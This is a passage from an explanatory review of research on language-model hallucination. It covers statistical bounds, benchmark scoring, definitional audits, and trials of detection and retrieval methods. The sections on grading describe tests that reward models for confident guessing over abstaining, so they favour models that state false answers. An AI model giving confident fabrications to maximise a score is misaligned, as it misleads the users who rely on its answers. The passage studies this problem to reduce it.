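where $H$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $M$ is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training documents $n$, and $C$ is the miscalibration, which is zero for a calibrated model. The ratio of true to false statements is at most $e^{-s}$, and the bound holds with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1%, a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are only about 0.0003 and 0.006. If $M$ is one half, at least 49% of what a calibrated model writes about lunches must be false.

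The theorem predicts different rates of hallucination for different kinds of fact. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, and little reason to expect invented references, because even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. The theorem therefore does not explain the false reference that Topaz missed, an example of one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because they have too little capacity to store all the real ones.

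Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They showed that any language model can also serve as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and erroneous. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The test for this classifier consists half of valid statements and half of random errors. If it misclassifies a share $m$ of them, the model's own error rate when it writes satisfies

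$$\text{err} \ge 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ is another measure of miscalibration. For the model with no information about a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies half of the test, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the true error rate of 364/365.

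This version also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. They attribute the errors to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, counts letters reliably.

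For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's minimum error rate depends on the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, the exact lower bound is 18%.

The formula is less useful for predicting how often a real chatbot will err. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to fit precise coefficients to it, but the values varied greatly with the model's type and size and with the data. They therefore studied only the general relationship between facts that appear once, miscalibration and hallucination. Miscalibration also depends on the true distribution of facts, which researchers often cannot observe outside an experiment.

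The bound also depends heavily on the third assumption. *Innovation* (2026) points out that if some unseen facts may be more common than others, the error term grows with the amount of training text and can cancel the bound entirely. Under Kalai and Vempala's formula for this case, with a million documents, the bound that was 49% in the lunch example would be above zero only if there were more than 600 million falsehoods for every fact. Detailed statements about lunches might meet that condition, but birthdays, with 364 wrong dates each, do not. The later theorem does apply to birthdays, but only by assuming that every date is equally likely.

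Kalai and Vempala do not think hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. The theorems apply to pretraining, and post-training can change the result. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after post-training. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theory, in which reducing a model's calibration can reduce hallucination.

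### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can reduce hallucination, but chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1/365 chance.

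Suppose two models know the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. One abstains on the other 400 and scores 600. The other guesses at random on those 400, gets about 100 right and scores about 700, but also gives about 300 false answers. A developer who trains models to do well on such a test will prefer the second.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) criticizes grading for the same reason and adds that post-training can also reward confident answers whether or not they are right.

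The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen level of confidence. If a model has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which does not match their formula). A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ points, so the model should abstain. A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of almost −3.

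Some examinations for people work similarly, including India's engineering entrance tests and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because only a model that is always right could be best at every unstated threshold. They also want it included in the main tests that developers already use, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence when many others reward guessing.

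The rule only helps a model whose confidence is realistic. Suppose a model is 95% confident of answers that are right only 60% of the time. With $t = 0.75$, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.8 points per answer, but it would lose 0.6. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose checking for what they call behavioural calibration, which means that a model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains when it is below.

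The paper's survey shows how tests grade answers, but not how much those grades influence training. The paper reports no experiment in which a developer changed the grading and hallucinations fell.

A later test offers some indirect evidence. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores abstentions, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with $t = 0.5$. All but three of the models the firm first tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

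Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the test as one of nine in the firm's overall ranking, so at least one prominent ranking no longer treats abstaining as failure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that Google model's improved place in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models on AA-Omniscience also fell, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) says this drop came without a loss of accuracy, "unlike some models". One would expect these improvements if grading matters, though the developers may have had other reasons to reduce guessing.

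### What a "hallucination rate" measures

These percentages are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version introduced in October 2026, defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

The formula leaves out right answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This means that when the model did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were false. Only one model had more right answers than GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%.

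Two invented models, each given 1,000 questions, show how much depends on the formula.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 180 | 200 |
| Abstentions | 120 | 600 |
| Hallucination rate, by the formula above | 60% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 20% | 50% |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | 52 | 0 |
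| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 3 | 16 | −40 |

Model B has a much lower hallucination rate than Model A, but it gives more false answers and fewer than a third as many right ones. A model with 990 right answers, ten wrong ones and no abstentions would have a rate of 100%, while a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, but it had neither the highest accuracy nor the best net score.

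The order of real models at the top of the ranking also changes depending on whether they are ranked by accuracy or net score. On the October version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers must have been wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If partial answers count as zero in the net score, Carbon must have been right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%.

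With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon scores 59. Carbon leads by 54 to 46 if each error loses one point, and by about 45 to 2 if each loses three. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so on these results it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

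Different tests can produce very different hallucination rates for the same model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement, then changed it to 2% the same day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both companies found that the newer model hallucinated less, but comparing OpenAI's 2% for Astra with Gemini 4 Argon's 4% would not show which of those two models was more reliable.

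### Abstaining and getting the task done

If hallucination is mainly a calibration problem, the remedy is to make a model's answers reflect its chance of being right. DeepSeek-V3 could have avoided the false birthdays without any new knowledge by responding differently when it lacked the answer. Hedging may be enough in some cases. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", so under their definition the hedged claim need not be a hallucination even if X is false.

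Calibration can indicate when a model should abstain, but it does not supply missing facts, such as the birthday the user asked for. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure may also be of little use. Model B left 600 of its 1,000 questions unanswered and was still wrong on half of the rest. Retrieval might supply the missing date, and abstaining would then be a last resort. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations but point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

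How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm an error does. Artificial Analysis argues that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that may fail can be useful in other work, such as writing a new feature for a program. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails. If a failed attempt does a tenth as much harm as a success does good, the scoring rule gives $t = 0.09$, so the model should try even when it has only a 10% chance of success. Kalai and colleagues want confidence thresholds in programming tests too, which is compatible with this argument if the threshold is low.

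For some errors, "I don't know" is a poor substitute for a better answer. A model that abstained when asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" would avoid a false answer, but the task is easy and another model can do it.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that missing knowledge does not explain every error. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. They also asked the models about the relevant facts separately. In the version that listed only the two names, error rates over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models made many errors even when they had answered the separate questions correctly.

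The same researchers set 500 problems about everyday choices, in which an obvious association pointed to the wrong answer. In a problem of this kind, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Error rates on the 500 problems ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues conclude that models often follow a common association instead of the facts they have. This weakens the view that hallucinations are mainly guesses about unknown facts, but it does not fully refute the calibration view. The models had to choose one of two options, so their error rates do not show whether they were unsure. If they were confident, neither a scoring rule that rewards abstention nor a detector that relies on signs of uncertainty would have prevented the errors.

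Abstention is also less attractive in translation because it leaves the reader with an untranslated sentence. Low confidence is more useful there as a signal to try again. For example, Guerreiro and colleagues replaced suspicious translations with better alternatives.

The calibration view fits least well when output is checked against a source document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must add unsupported material to a summary, because a program that can check the summary against the article can filter out such additions. A model's confidence in a fact also doesn't show whether the article contains it. The year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary was correct but not in the article, and a well-calibrated model could have been sure of it.

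## Whether the label has shaped what researchers study

Since a test of calibration might miss the unsupported year in the Goldsmith summary, a researcher who chose a test merely because it had "hallucination" in its name could choose the wrong one. The worry about the word rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The word covers failures that differ in kind.
2. Researchers choose their problems and measures by the word.
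3. They therefore aim remedies at the wrong failure.

The printed patch, the wrong birthday and the unrelated translation are good evidence that the failures differ, but not that researchers confuse them. A word can have different meanings without causing confusion, as "cell" does for biologists and prison officers. The claim that the label has shaped research needs evidence that the word itself affects what researchers do.

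### Definitions and measures in 103 papers

For *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (2024), Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues searched the main archive of papers on language technology for "hallucination" and related words. They found 164 papers published by 19 April 2024 and kept the 103 that discussed the subject in some depth. Only 44 of these defined the term, and only 29 followed an existing framework.

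They compared the definitions by listing eight attributes, such as confidence, nonsense and conflict with the facts, and checking which ones each definition combined. They found 31 different combinations, which they call frameworks. This count probably overstates the disagreement, because eight attributes allow 255 combinations, and two papers that differ only in whether they mention fluency could count as having different frameworks.

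The definitions also varied with the task:

| Task | Papers | What the definitions mostly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 38 | Fluency, false claims, intrinsic and extrinsic errors |
| Summaries | 16 | Intrinsic and extrinsic errors |
| Turning data into text | 14 | Intrinsic and extrinsic errors |
| Translation | 12 | Extrinsic errors, rarely intrinsic ones |
| Captions for images and video | 8 | Intrinsic and extrinsic errors, false claims |
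| Making extra training data | 8 | Often no definition |
| Other | 7 | A mixture, including false claims and nonsense |

This is roughly what one would expect if researchers started with a task and adapted the word to it. If they had started with the word, its definitions should be more similar across tasks.

The variety of measures also suggests that the word has not determined how researchers study hallucination. Of the 103 papers, 87 tried to measure it. About 35% of those used statistical scores such as ROUGE, with 25 different scores among them. Another 26% used one of 18 datasets or models made for the purpose, such as CHAIR. About 10% relied on human judges, and 28% combined human judges with statistical scores. If the word had guided their choices, researchers would probably have settled on fewer measures. Some of the measures were poor choices, but not obviously because of the word.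 Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE is a poor measure of faithfulness, but researchers had used it to score summaries for years before they began to discuss hallucination.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also surveyed researchers and practitioners, 171 of whom gave usable answers. Later work has quoted one of the results loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, for example, write that 40.46% preferred the term "fabrication". But 54.32% of the respondents preferred "hallucination" or had no other term to offer, and the 40.46% is a share of the rest. As a share of all respondents, it is

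$$(1 - 0.5432) \times 0.4046 \approx 0.18$$

or about 18%. The number of respondents is itself uncertain, because the published percentages fit 162 answers and not 171. (88 out of 162 is 54.32%, but no whole number out of 171 gives that figure.) If 162 is right, about 30 people suggested "fabrication".

### Measures that follow the word

One question in the same survey does support the second premise. It asked how often people came across "hallucinated" content, defined as content that was factually incorrect or unrelated to the input. About 47% answered "occasionally" and 29% "frequently". Someone who had seen only wrong birthdays could have given the same answer as someone who had seen only unrelated translations, so the results don't show which failure is common.

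Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, describes many papers, datasets and research contests that treat hallucination as a yes-or-no matter. He objects that this ignores how serious each error is. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care. Wrongly saying that the patient's wife was vomiting is less serious.

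A clearer example is a questionnaire from Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. People who have just used a chatbot rate ten statements about it, two for each of five qualities: factual accuracy, reliability of sources, logical coherence, deceptiveness and response to guidance. The score for quality $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{p_i - n_i}{4}$$

where $p_i$ is the user's agreement with the favourable statement and $n_i$ the agreement with the unfavourable one, each from −2 to +2. The overall score is the average of the five.

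Suppose one chatbot invents references and scores −1 for sources, while another repeats its errors after the user has corrected it and scores −1 for response to guidance. If each scores 0.5 on the other four qualities, both have an overall score of 0.2. Searching a library catalogue would help with the first chatbot's fault but not with the second's.

The word seems to have influenced what this measure covers. Its designers took the five qualities from failures described in the literature on hallucination. They considered calling it a scale of perceived reliability, but thought that name would suggest something broader than the questions covered. Still, they report the five scores separately, which would distinguish the two chatbots. In their trial, 193 people gave average scores of 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for deceptiveness, where a higher score means less deceptive.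 The designers warn that the scale records users' impressions and does not detect hallucinations.

### What human judges checked

Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed studies in which people judged the output. They screened 12,418 papers published from 2019 to 2024 in leading language technology venues. Of these, 1,405 mentioned hallucination, and 731 of those also mentioned human evaluation. They ranked the 731 by how often the relevant terms occurred, read the top 150 for relevance, and ended with 64 separate evaluations of text.

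Only seven papers checked output against outside knowledge. Most checked it against the source the system had been given, and in 11 it was unclear what the judges had used. Of the 64 evaluations, 49 appeared in 2023 and 2024, when people were already asking chatbots questions without supplying a source, so the judges may have been checking for the wrong kind of error.

An inherited definition could explain this. Maynez and colleagues had defined hallucination relative to the source article, and researchers who adopted their definition may also have adopted the practice of checking output against a source, even where the truth of a statement mattered more. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the tasks called for a source. Summaries made up 31 of the evaluations and data-to-text systems another nine, and researchers normally evaluate both by comparing the output with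 the input.

The mix of tasks explains most of the result. Dialogue and question answering accounted for only six evaluations each, so the number using outside knowledge would have been small even if all 12 had done so. The question-answering evaluations also used the most varied references. If an inherited definition had determined the choice of reference, these evaluations should also have kept to a source, but six are too few to settle the matter.

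This does not explain why so many of the evaluations concerned summaries. Conversation was the largest group in the audit of 103 papers, so researchers had not neglected it in general. Part of the reason may be that a judge can check a summary against a single article, but may have to search widely to check a chatbot's claims. The selection method may also have contributed, because it would have excluded a study that called its errors "factual inconsistencies" throughout.

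The judges' categories were often crude. Twenty-four papers treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, 12 used a yes-or-no division, 20 used several types and 11 were unclear. These figures add up to 67, so at least one is slightly off or some evaluations appear twice. Some definitions were tailored to the task. One, for hospital discharge notes, counted missing information as well as incorrect information, although an omission adds nothing false. Another depended on whether a newspaper would have to print a correction.

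Treating hallucination as one thing makes it harder to match a remedy to a failure, which gives some support to the argument. But researchers may treat it that way out of habit, not because the word has confused them. Of 24 authors Kim and colleagues surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had made the distinction.

Ready-made tests could give the label more influence over what researchers study. The share of papers mentioning hallucination that also mentioned human evaluation fell from 64% in 2019 to 44% in 2024. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that standard benchmarks and language models acting as judges are replacing human evaluation. Researchers who design a human evaluation have to decide what the judges should check, but they can skip that decision if they download a "hallucination benchmark" instead.

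### How the definition moved after ChatGPT

The review by Maleki and colleagues covers more fields. They searched fourteen databases, including medical ones, and drew their 333 definitions from the 3,753 records they found. Hardly any of the definitions from before ChatGPT came from outside computer science. The list contains 51 definitions from 2017 to 2022 and 282 from the first nine months of 2023.

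The meaning changed as the word spread. Of the 18 definitions from 2017 to 2020, 15 refer to an input or a source text. In the full collection, half the papers are about academic work (88) or health (82), and 23 are about summaries or translation. The definitions in the academic and health papers mostly concern factual errors. Doctors and academics who worried about false statements changed the definition to fit that problem, rather than switching to checking summaries to fit the older definition.

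The review is better evidence of the general shift than of differences between fields. Maleki and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5 to extract what the definitions in each field had in common. They cut 17,000 Google Scholar results to 89 by requiring exact phrases such as "AI hallucination", which probably favoured papers written for general readers. Some of the disagreements they report are also slight. In translation, one paper describes hallucinations as fluent but irrelevant, another as fluent but inadequate, and a third as abnormal and unrelated to the source. Researchers using these three definitions could well have been studying the same failure.

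### Whether other fields lost work

If the label had drawn researchers away from calibration, adversarial attacks or unfamiliar inputs, work on those subjects should have suffered as "hallucination" spread. In the venues that Schmidtová and colleagues screened, the share of papers mentioning hallucination rose from 2.0% (36 papers) in 2019 to 24.5% (748 papers) in 2024. Most of the 2024 papers only mentioned the word, and 47 had it in their titles.

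The best yearly comparison is in *LLLMs*, a survey by Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) of research on the limitations of language models. They collected almost 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025, used a language model to pick out 14,648 that discussed such limitations, and sorted these by subject. A paper could belong to several subjects. The table gives each subject's share of all papers about language models on the preprint site arXiv.

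| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 1.28% | 4.14% | 4.64% | 4.40% |
| Overconfidence and calibration | 0.45% | 0.83% | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Security, including adversarial attacks | 1.04% | 2.74% | 3.78% | 3.68% |
| Generalization | 5.88% | 5.99% | 5.83% | 5.95% |

The categories do not match the older fields exactly. "Security" includes attempts to make chatbots produce harmful text, and "generalization" covers failures on new tasks as well as new domains. But papers were sorted by what their abstracts discussed, so a paper on calibration could count as a calibration paper whether or not it used the word "hallucination".

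None of the shares fell over the period as a whole. Security's share grew about as fast as hallucination's, to roughly three and a half times its 2022 level, and overconfidence's share about doubled. Generalization's share held steady. But the number of arXiv papers that passed the survey's keyword filter for language models rose from 5,726 in 2022 to 27,700 in 2024, so the number of papers on generalization must have grown several-fold too.

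The share of papers on limitations that covered generalization fell from about 35% in 2022 to 20%. "Hallucination" is unlikely to be the main reason, since its own share rose only modestly. The shares for security, alignment with human values, and the combination of text with images rose more clearly.

Calibration is the least certain case. Kostikova and colleagues also tried a sorting method that allowed each paper only one subject. On the arXiv papers, this method produced no separate group for overconfidence and put some of that work under hallucination, a result that, taken alone, could give the impression that one field had absorbed the other. On papers from leading conferences and one journal, the same method produced a separate group on uncertainty, which included calibration and sensitivity to the wording of prompts. Between 2022 and 2024, that group grew from 0.6% to 2.9% of papers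 about language models, about as fast as hallucination, which grew from 0.8% to 3.7%.

Research on adversarial examples continues under its own name. Nicholas Carlini's well-known list of papers on the subject had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A continuation at Waseda, which uses a program trained on the original list to choose papers, had added 2,806 more by 1 September 2026, or roughly 240 a month.

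These counts make it unlikely that the term "hallucination" has deprived neighbouring fields of research, although they cannot show how much more those fields would have grown without it. The survey of limitations also begins in 2022, when translation researchers had already been using the word for five years, so it would miss any earlier effect.

### Why the reviews cannot show a cause

The three reviews show that researchers use "hallucination" inconsistently, but they can't show whether the word changed what researchers studied. That would require a comparison with similar researchers who didn't use it, and all three reviews include only papers that used "hallucination" or a close substitute.

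The label's effect on research is hard to separate from other causes. ChatGPT changed which systems researchers studied at about the same time as it made the word popular. The choice of task can determine both what researchers call errors and how they measure them, as it seems to have done for summaries. The tests that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucinations would encourage models to guess no matter what the resulting errors were called.

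Even when researchers choose a remedy that looks misdirected, the label may not have influenced them. Müller, Rios and Sennrich borrowed defensive distillation from work on image classifiers, and it did little for their translations. But they were studying robustness, which the technique was meant to provide, so that goal explains their choice better than the word "hallucination" does.

A fairer test would compare papers on the same failure and the same task that use different words. Some researchers who work on summaries write about "factual inconsistency" instead of hallucination. Let $H$ be the share of papers using "hallucination" that apply a mismatched test, such as checking only the article when the concern is whether a claim is true. Let $F$ be the same share for papers that use "factual inconsistency". The effect of the word after the release of ChatGPT could then be estimated as

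$$(H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}) - (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}})$$

If mismatched tests rose from 10% to 30% in the first group and from 10% to 25% in the second, the estimated effect would be five percentage points, and the other 15 points of the first group's rise would have happened anyway. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful because authors choose their own words, and those who choose "hallucination" may already differ in the systems they study or the readers they hope to reach.

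An experiment would avoid that problem. It could give researchers the same faulty outputs, described as "hallucinations" to a randomly chosen half of the researchers and as "unsupported statements" to the rest. Each researcher would then choose a test and propose a remedy. If the "hallucinations" group more often chose a test that did not fit the errors, the wording would be the likely cause.

### What a shared name may have helped

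The word may also have done some good by drawing more people to the problem. A paper about fluent but unrelated translations would once have interested mainly translation researchers. Doctors, lawyers and journalists now recognise the term "hallucination". But the evidence for this benefit is no better than the evidence for harm, since chatbots' false statements would have attracted attention under any name.

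*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the shared name "hallucination" but distinguishes hallucinations from factual errors, so a researcher looking for a hallucination benchmark may come across a distinction that the word alone does not convey.

A shared name also makes it easier to compare methods from different tasks. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, by Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, tested six sets of measures for detecting hallucinations on four datasets and the output of 37 language models. Researchers had designed many such measures for one task or subject, some to check faithfulness and others to check facts, and had not established whether they worked elsewhere. Grouping them all under "hallucination" made it an obvious question to test.

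## Whether remedies work on every kind of error

A remedy can lower a system's "hallucination rate" and still miss some of the failures it counts. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 70 because it lacks a fact and 30 because it misreads a document. A remedy that supplies half of the missing facts reduces the total to 65, but it doesn't help somebody who uses the system only to summarise documents. If this happens often, the argument's third premise is correct that researchers are aiming remedies at the wrong failure, whether or not the word "hallucination" is the reason.

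Kim and colleagues tested most directly whether remedies work on every kind of error. They sorted wrong answers by whether rewording the question fixed them, then measured how well 14 published methods handled each kind.

### The rephrasing test

Kim and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for a wrong answer that expresses no doubt. They divide such answers using an idea from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark.

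Suppose a language model also answers "two". The researchers would ask again in up to 30 wordings that mean the same and contain no hint, such as "What number of each animal did Moses bring aboard the ark?" They would also vary the instructions and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The label depends on all the answers together:

- If at least one answer is right, for example "None, it was Noah", the error is a *semantic illusion*. The model seems to have the fact but did not use it.
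- If every answer is wrong and at least one expresses doubt, the label is *expressed uncertainty*, which does not count as hallucination.
- If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a *confabulation*. The model probably lacks the fact or cannot reach it.

Simple changes to the prompt should therefore correct semantic illusions, while confabulations should require new information. Testing ten wordings gave nearly the same labels as testing 30. Testing more wordings can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the model cannot answer correctly under any wording.

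Lucky guesses may explain some of the semantic illusions. For half of them, the two models in the trial correctly answered no more than 17% (Gemma) or 13% (Llama) of the wordings. A model picking at random among six plausible answers would also be right about 17% of the time, and over 30 wordings it would almost certainly be right at least once. Kim and colleagues checked that the new wordings did not hint at the right answer by making it more probable, but this check does not rule out lucky guesses.

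Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% defined it as any factual error, 35% as a confident error, 21% as a departure from a source and 4% as inconsistency. They judged that in 48 of the papers, at least some of the errors needed new knowledge to fix, and 41 of those papers had not tested whether rewording the question removed the errors. Their headline figure, 11% of all the papers, is lower because it leaves out papers that failed two earlier filters. The count of 41 overstates the neglect, since it includes collections of test questions and work on summaries, where rewording a question is not an obvious test.

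Of the 24 researchers surveyed who had written such papers, 19 said that whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it was an important way to sort hallucinations. No more than four chose the type of task. The sample is small, but the researchers answered before seeing the three labels, so the labels cannot have influenced their answers.

### A trial of 14 methods

Kim and colleagues ran the 14 methods on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered short factual questions without documents. Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty, such as doubtful wording, disagreement between several answers or patterns in the model's internal activity. The table shows the averages for those seven, with the standard deviation between methods after each ±.

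| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, from 0 to 1 | 0.43 ± 0.20 | 0.54 ± 0.21 | 0.61 ± 0.25 |
| Errors missed | 35.6% ± 24.7 | 34.2% ± 25.6 | 22.9% ± 21.4 |
| Detected errors corrected | 29.5% ± 7.5 | 3.9% ± 7.3 | 0.0% |

The gap in correction is the firmest result because it is over three times the spread between methods. But the 3.9% average for corrected confabulations combines very different results. With a spread of 7.3 points, at least one method corrected far more than 3.9%, while others corrected almost none. The differences in detection are weak evidence because they are small compared with the variation between methods.

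Semantic illusions made up 62% of the errors and confabulations 36%. If the methods had detected each kind equally often, they would have corrected about 20% of all detected errors. Readers could not have told from that overall score that almost all the corrections were to one kind of error.

When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The correction rates stayed about the same, at 30.4% for semantic illusions and 2.2% for confabulations. The methods now missed half of the confabulations, though few were left to measure.

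Kim and colleagues conclude that many hallucination detectors mostly detect admitted uncertainty, because it received the highest scores. This conclusion is less secure than the result on correction. A question is labeled "expressed uncertainty" if the model expresses doubt in response to any variation of it, but the detectors saw only the original question. The model may have answered the original with a confident falsehood, which should get a high score. This probably happened with many of the questions that changed label when the invitation was added, because the model had previously answered every variation of them wrongly and without doubt.

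Different signals suited different errors. Doubtful wording was best for detecting expressed uncertainty, and comparing several answers was best for correcting semantic illusions. Of the uncertainty signals, internal activity was best for both detecting and correcting confabulations. Each signal group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group.

Three methods outside the group of seven drew on external knowledge. They corrected about 20% of confabulations, far more than the methods that worked during or after generation, and an even larger share of semantic illusions. External knowledge therefore helped with both kinds, although a method that needed fewer resources might have fixed some of the semantic illusions.

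An obvious objection is that the main result is circular. If a confabulation is an error that rewording does not fix, methods that work through the prompt are bound to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were not given the rewordings or the labels, and that the gap also appears with methods that use the model's internal activity without rewording anything.

The reply addresses only the simplest form of the objection. A question that a model gets wrong in every wording is probably hard, and any method should correct fewer errors on hard questions. The gap could therefore reflect differences in difficulty as well as two kinds of error. Comparing questions that other models get wrong equally often would help separate these explanations.

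### Whether the fact was in the training data

Kim and colleagues infer from a model's answers whether it has a fact. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) looked for the facts in training text. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks. Software split most of the responses into small units, such as single claims or package names, and checked each against a reference, such as a package registry or the article the model had to summarise.

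They then searched large text collections for some of the errors and found different origins for different tasks:

- **Senators' education.** When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was commonly in the training text.
- **Software packages.** Between 38% and 72% of the non-existent packages that each model named were in the text. Some were real packages under an old or different name, and others were files that existed only within somebody's own project.
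- **Impossible meetings.** Some prompts asked about a famous meeting between two people whose lives had not overlapped. When a model described one, the text rarely mentioned both people in the same document, so it was unlikely to have copied the story.

Errors with these different origins need different remedies. Removing misleading package names from the training text would not correct the errors about senators' colleges, because the text already gave those colleges correctly. However, OLMo was the only one of the models whose training data was public. For the others, Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections likely to resemble the training data.

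A model with a low rate on one task could have a high rate on another. Alpaca 7B, a small model, invented no packages, but 70% of the claims in its summaries lacked support. On the six tasks that called for an answer rather than a refusal, GPT-4's rates ran from 3% for summaries to 86% for yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, senators and flight connections. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but they show that an average over tasks would be a poor guide to the rate on any one task.

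### What retrieval can repair

Retrieval is the main practical remedy for missing facts. In the study by Shuster and colleagues, it cut the share of chatbot replies with errors by almost 90%. Ravichander and colleagues expect it to help most with obscure facts, if the collection being searched contains them. If it doesn't, they suggest that the model express uncertainty.

Retrieval cannot help when the model already has the right document and misreads it. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in news summaries by the more reliable models. In 83 of them the model had misrepresented the article, often by attaching the wrong person or action to an event. The other 17 added outside material, and 11 of those came from a single small model.

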